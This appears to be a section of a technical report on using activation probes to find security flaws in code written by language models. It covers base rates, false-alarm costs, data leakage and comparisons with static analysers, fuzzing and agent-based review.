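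Requiring two analysers to agree can still miss most vulnerable programs. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, 76% of the flags that CodeQL and Semgrep shared were right, but these covered only 30% of the vulnerable programs. It is better to run attack tests where they exist, and to have people check a random sample of both flagged and cleared programs.

### Fitting and testing the probe

Leakage from random splits can greatly inflate scores. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a comparison in which vulnerability detectors had F1 scores of around 68% on an older data set with a lot of leakage, but only about 3% to 35% on carefully deduplicated data. The data sets also differ in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

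The auditor should put all the code from an open-source project in either the training set or the test set, and do the same with all the code the model wrote for a given task, including code from reworded prompts. The probe should also beat simple rules based on length or vocabulary, since otherwise there is no reason to look inside the model.

Testing a probe on types of flaw absent from its training data matters only if the auditor wants it to detect flaws in general. A probe for missing path checks can fail on SQL injection and still be useful. But an auditor who expects a probe to catch unfamiliar flaws has to leave whole groups of similar types out of training and test the probe on them.

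A probe that ranks programs well still needs a threshold to classify a single program. At a threshold of 0.5, Wiryadi's probes correctly classified 72% to 77% of single functions for types of flaw that were in the training data. For other types, he reports only how well the probes rank pairs, and he describes a calibrated threshold as the main step towards deployment.

The probe's probabilities also reflect how common flaws were in its training data. Suppose half of the training programs were flawed and the probe gives a new program an 80% probability of being flawed, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of real programs are flawed, the auditor has to multiply those odds by 0.05/0.95, which gives odds of about 0.21, or a probability of 17%.

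### When flaws are rare

Rare flaws make a weak probe much less useful than its AUROC suggests. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 programs, of which 50 (5%) are flawed. The probe has an AUROC of 0.65, about the best that linear probes achieved on single C functions in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*. Assume that the scores of secure and flawed programs follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

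d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.65) ≈ 0.545

If the scores in each group are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 20% of the secure programs lies 0.842 standard deviations above their average. That is 0.842 − 0.545 = 0.297 standard deviations above the average of the flawed programs, so the threshold flags about 38% of them.

The probe therefore flags 209 programs, of which 19 (9%) are flawed and 190 are secure. It misses another 31 flawed programs. A random sample of 209 programs would contain about 10 flawed ones, so the probe finds nearly twice as many.

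A stricter threshold or a better probe changes the balance, as this table shows for the same 5% rate of flaws:

| AUROC | Secure programs flagged | Flawed programs caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 20% | 38% | 9% |
| 0.65 | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 73% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Each false flag takes time to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at a company, reports that checking one analyser warning by hand takes about 20 minutes. At that rate, reading all 209 flagged programs would take 70 hours, or 3.7 hours per flaw found, compared with 6.7 hours per flaw when choosing programs at random. Reading them would probably take longer than this, because an analyser's warning identifies a line and a problem, while most probes give only a score.

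In the same study, language models took 2 to 110 seconds to check a warning. The best methods, which combined a model with static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms. These methods worked from an analyser's report, so they might do worse with only a score.

A few flawed programs can be enough to reveal a failure mode, so an audit doesn't need to catch them all. But the probe may miss one kind of failure completely, and reading more flagged programs won't reveal it. So the auditor should also read a random sample of the unflagged programs. In the example, about 4% of these are flawed, so a sample of 100 would contain about four flawed programs.

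### Checking a change instead of a program

Code review is a better use for a probe because every proposed change has a before and an after version to compare. Melo and colleagues suggest measuring whether a change moves the model's activation towards the secure or the vulnerable side.

The direction ordered 87–88% of matched pairs correctly, but each pair was known to contain a vulnerable version. Such pairs are rare in a real project, where most changes neither add nor remove a vulnerability.

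For a rough estimate, suppose as before that a security fix shifts the score on average by 1.15 times the spread of such shifts. Suppose also that 5% of changes introduce a flaw and shift the score equally far in the opposite direction, and that harmless changes have the same spread but no average shift. A threshold that flags 20% of the harmless changes then catches 62% of the harmful ones, and 14% of the flagged changes are harmful. These figures are clearly better than 38% and 9%.

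The advantage could easily disappear in practice. Shifts from harmless changes could plausibly vary twice as much, because new features often involve more code than a security fix. The method would then catch only 30% of the harmful changes at the same false-alarm rate, and 7% of its flags would be correct. And if the direction mainly tracks added code, a new feature with a security hole could look like a security improvement. A team should measure both effects on its own past changes before relying on the method.

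### Confirming the flaws

A flag counts as a finding only when someone shows that the program is flawed, ideally by attacking it. The auditor also has to check that programs without the flaw still work. Dai and colleagues examined cases where a method for making code safer had turned a working but insecure program from DeepSeek-Coder into one that passed the security scan but failed its functional tests. In 60% to 92% of these cases, depending on the method, it had simply removed the risky code.

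To confirm a failure mode, the auditor also needs new tasks. In the internal tool example, the model could write programs for 50 new tasks, with and without that phrase in the prompt. If the path check is missing from 30% of the programs written with the phrase in the prompt and 10% of those written without it, the phrase makes the failure more likely. This test also works on closed models, and it is valid even if the probe that led to it was measuring something else.

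### Testing the cause

An auditor can change the prompt to find which condition affects the failure, then change the activations to help find how the model produces it. One way to change the activations is to add a steering vector for the missing check, using the reversed vector and random vectors as controls.

The probe from the earlier steps is a poor source for the steering vector. Yan and Yao found that steering along their probes' weights worked less well than steering along the difference in means for all five types of flaw. A probe's accuracy is also weak evidence of which attention heads influence the code, so the auditor should choose heads by knocking them out and checking how the code changes.

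Steering towards one trait can also change unrelated behaviour, including whether a model refuses harmful requests, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026).

### Other ways of finding flaws

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | Main cost | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | An open model and labelled examples | Mainly flaws like those in training | Building the training data | A score |
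| Static analyser | Source code | Flaws that match its rules | Checking false alarms | A line and a rule |
| Tests | A program that runs | Failures that someone thought to test for | Writing the tests | A failed test |
| Fuzzing | A program that builds, and an entry point for inputs | Mostly crashes and memory errors | Set-up and computing time | An input that triggers the flaw |
| Review by a strong model | Source code and paid access | Many types, including some that span several files | Model fees and false alarms | A written explanation |

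A strong model with access to the whole project finds far more vulnerabilities than static analysers do. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 192 (72%) using Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's Codex found 165 (62%) using GPT-5.4, and CodeQL found 37 (14%). On the C and C++ projects, 32% of the two agents' warnings were correct, compared with about 1% of CodeQL's. The vulnerabilities were already public, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in training. But newer models are available and may do better.

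False alarms remain a serious problem. The team also ran all its tools on current versions of 24 projects and modules, and 92% of the 6,442 warnings it sampled were false. For the best tool, 9% were false on C and C++ and 32% on Java. Codex, one of the tools under test, labelled most of these warnings, and people checked only a sample. The tools can also be expensive, with one specialised tool, running on an older model, costing up to $1,248 per project.

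When the researchers listed the functions each project uses to allocate and free memory, Codex found 90% of memory leaks instead of 68%, and CodeQL found 56% instead of 6%. A probe that reads one function at a time also lacks this information.

Teams that can't send their code to an outside company have weaker options. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested agents built on open models, which never found more than 25% of the flaws and had false-positive rates of 49% to 90%. A probe on an open model may be most useful to these teams.

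Fuzzing runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs and records those that make it crash, so it largely avoids false alarms. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined fuzzing with language models that suggest where to look. It found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities from the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Claude Code, using the older Opus 4.5, found 26 with up to two hours of human guidance per task. Successful searches cost about $19 to $35 on average. However, the researchers gave both systems the right entry point and error detector for each flaw.

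Fuzzing wouldn't catch the missing path check in the internal tool unless someone wrote a detector for it, because reading the wrong file doesn't make a program crash. Sheng and colleagues' system also can't handle attacks that need several separate inputs. Security tests can cover both cases, but *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) notes that building the test cases takes a lot of work.

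A probe might filter programs before a more expensive review. *OpenAnt* (2026) reports that static filtering cut the cost of reviewing code with a language model by more than 96%. The probe in the example above would cut the number of programs to review by 79%, but it would also discard 62% of the flawed ones. It would need a much higher AUROC to be a useful filter.

### Use outside experiments

These methods still seem to be at the research stage. Wiryadi leaves connecting his probe to a coding agent for future work, and Melo and colleagues describe theirs as an analysis of representations, not a complete system. Neither they nor Yan and Yao report that a developer or laboratory has used their methods in practice. A company could use such probes without publishing anything, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that nobody does.

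Developers can also use probes to screen users' requests for misuse, such as attempts to get malware written. These probes are meant to detect harmful intent in the request, so their success would not show that a probe can audit generated code. A model can write a program with a serious vulnerability in response to a harmless request for an internal file tool, and it can write code with no vulnerabilities when asked for malware.
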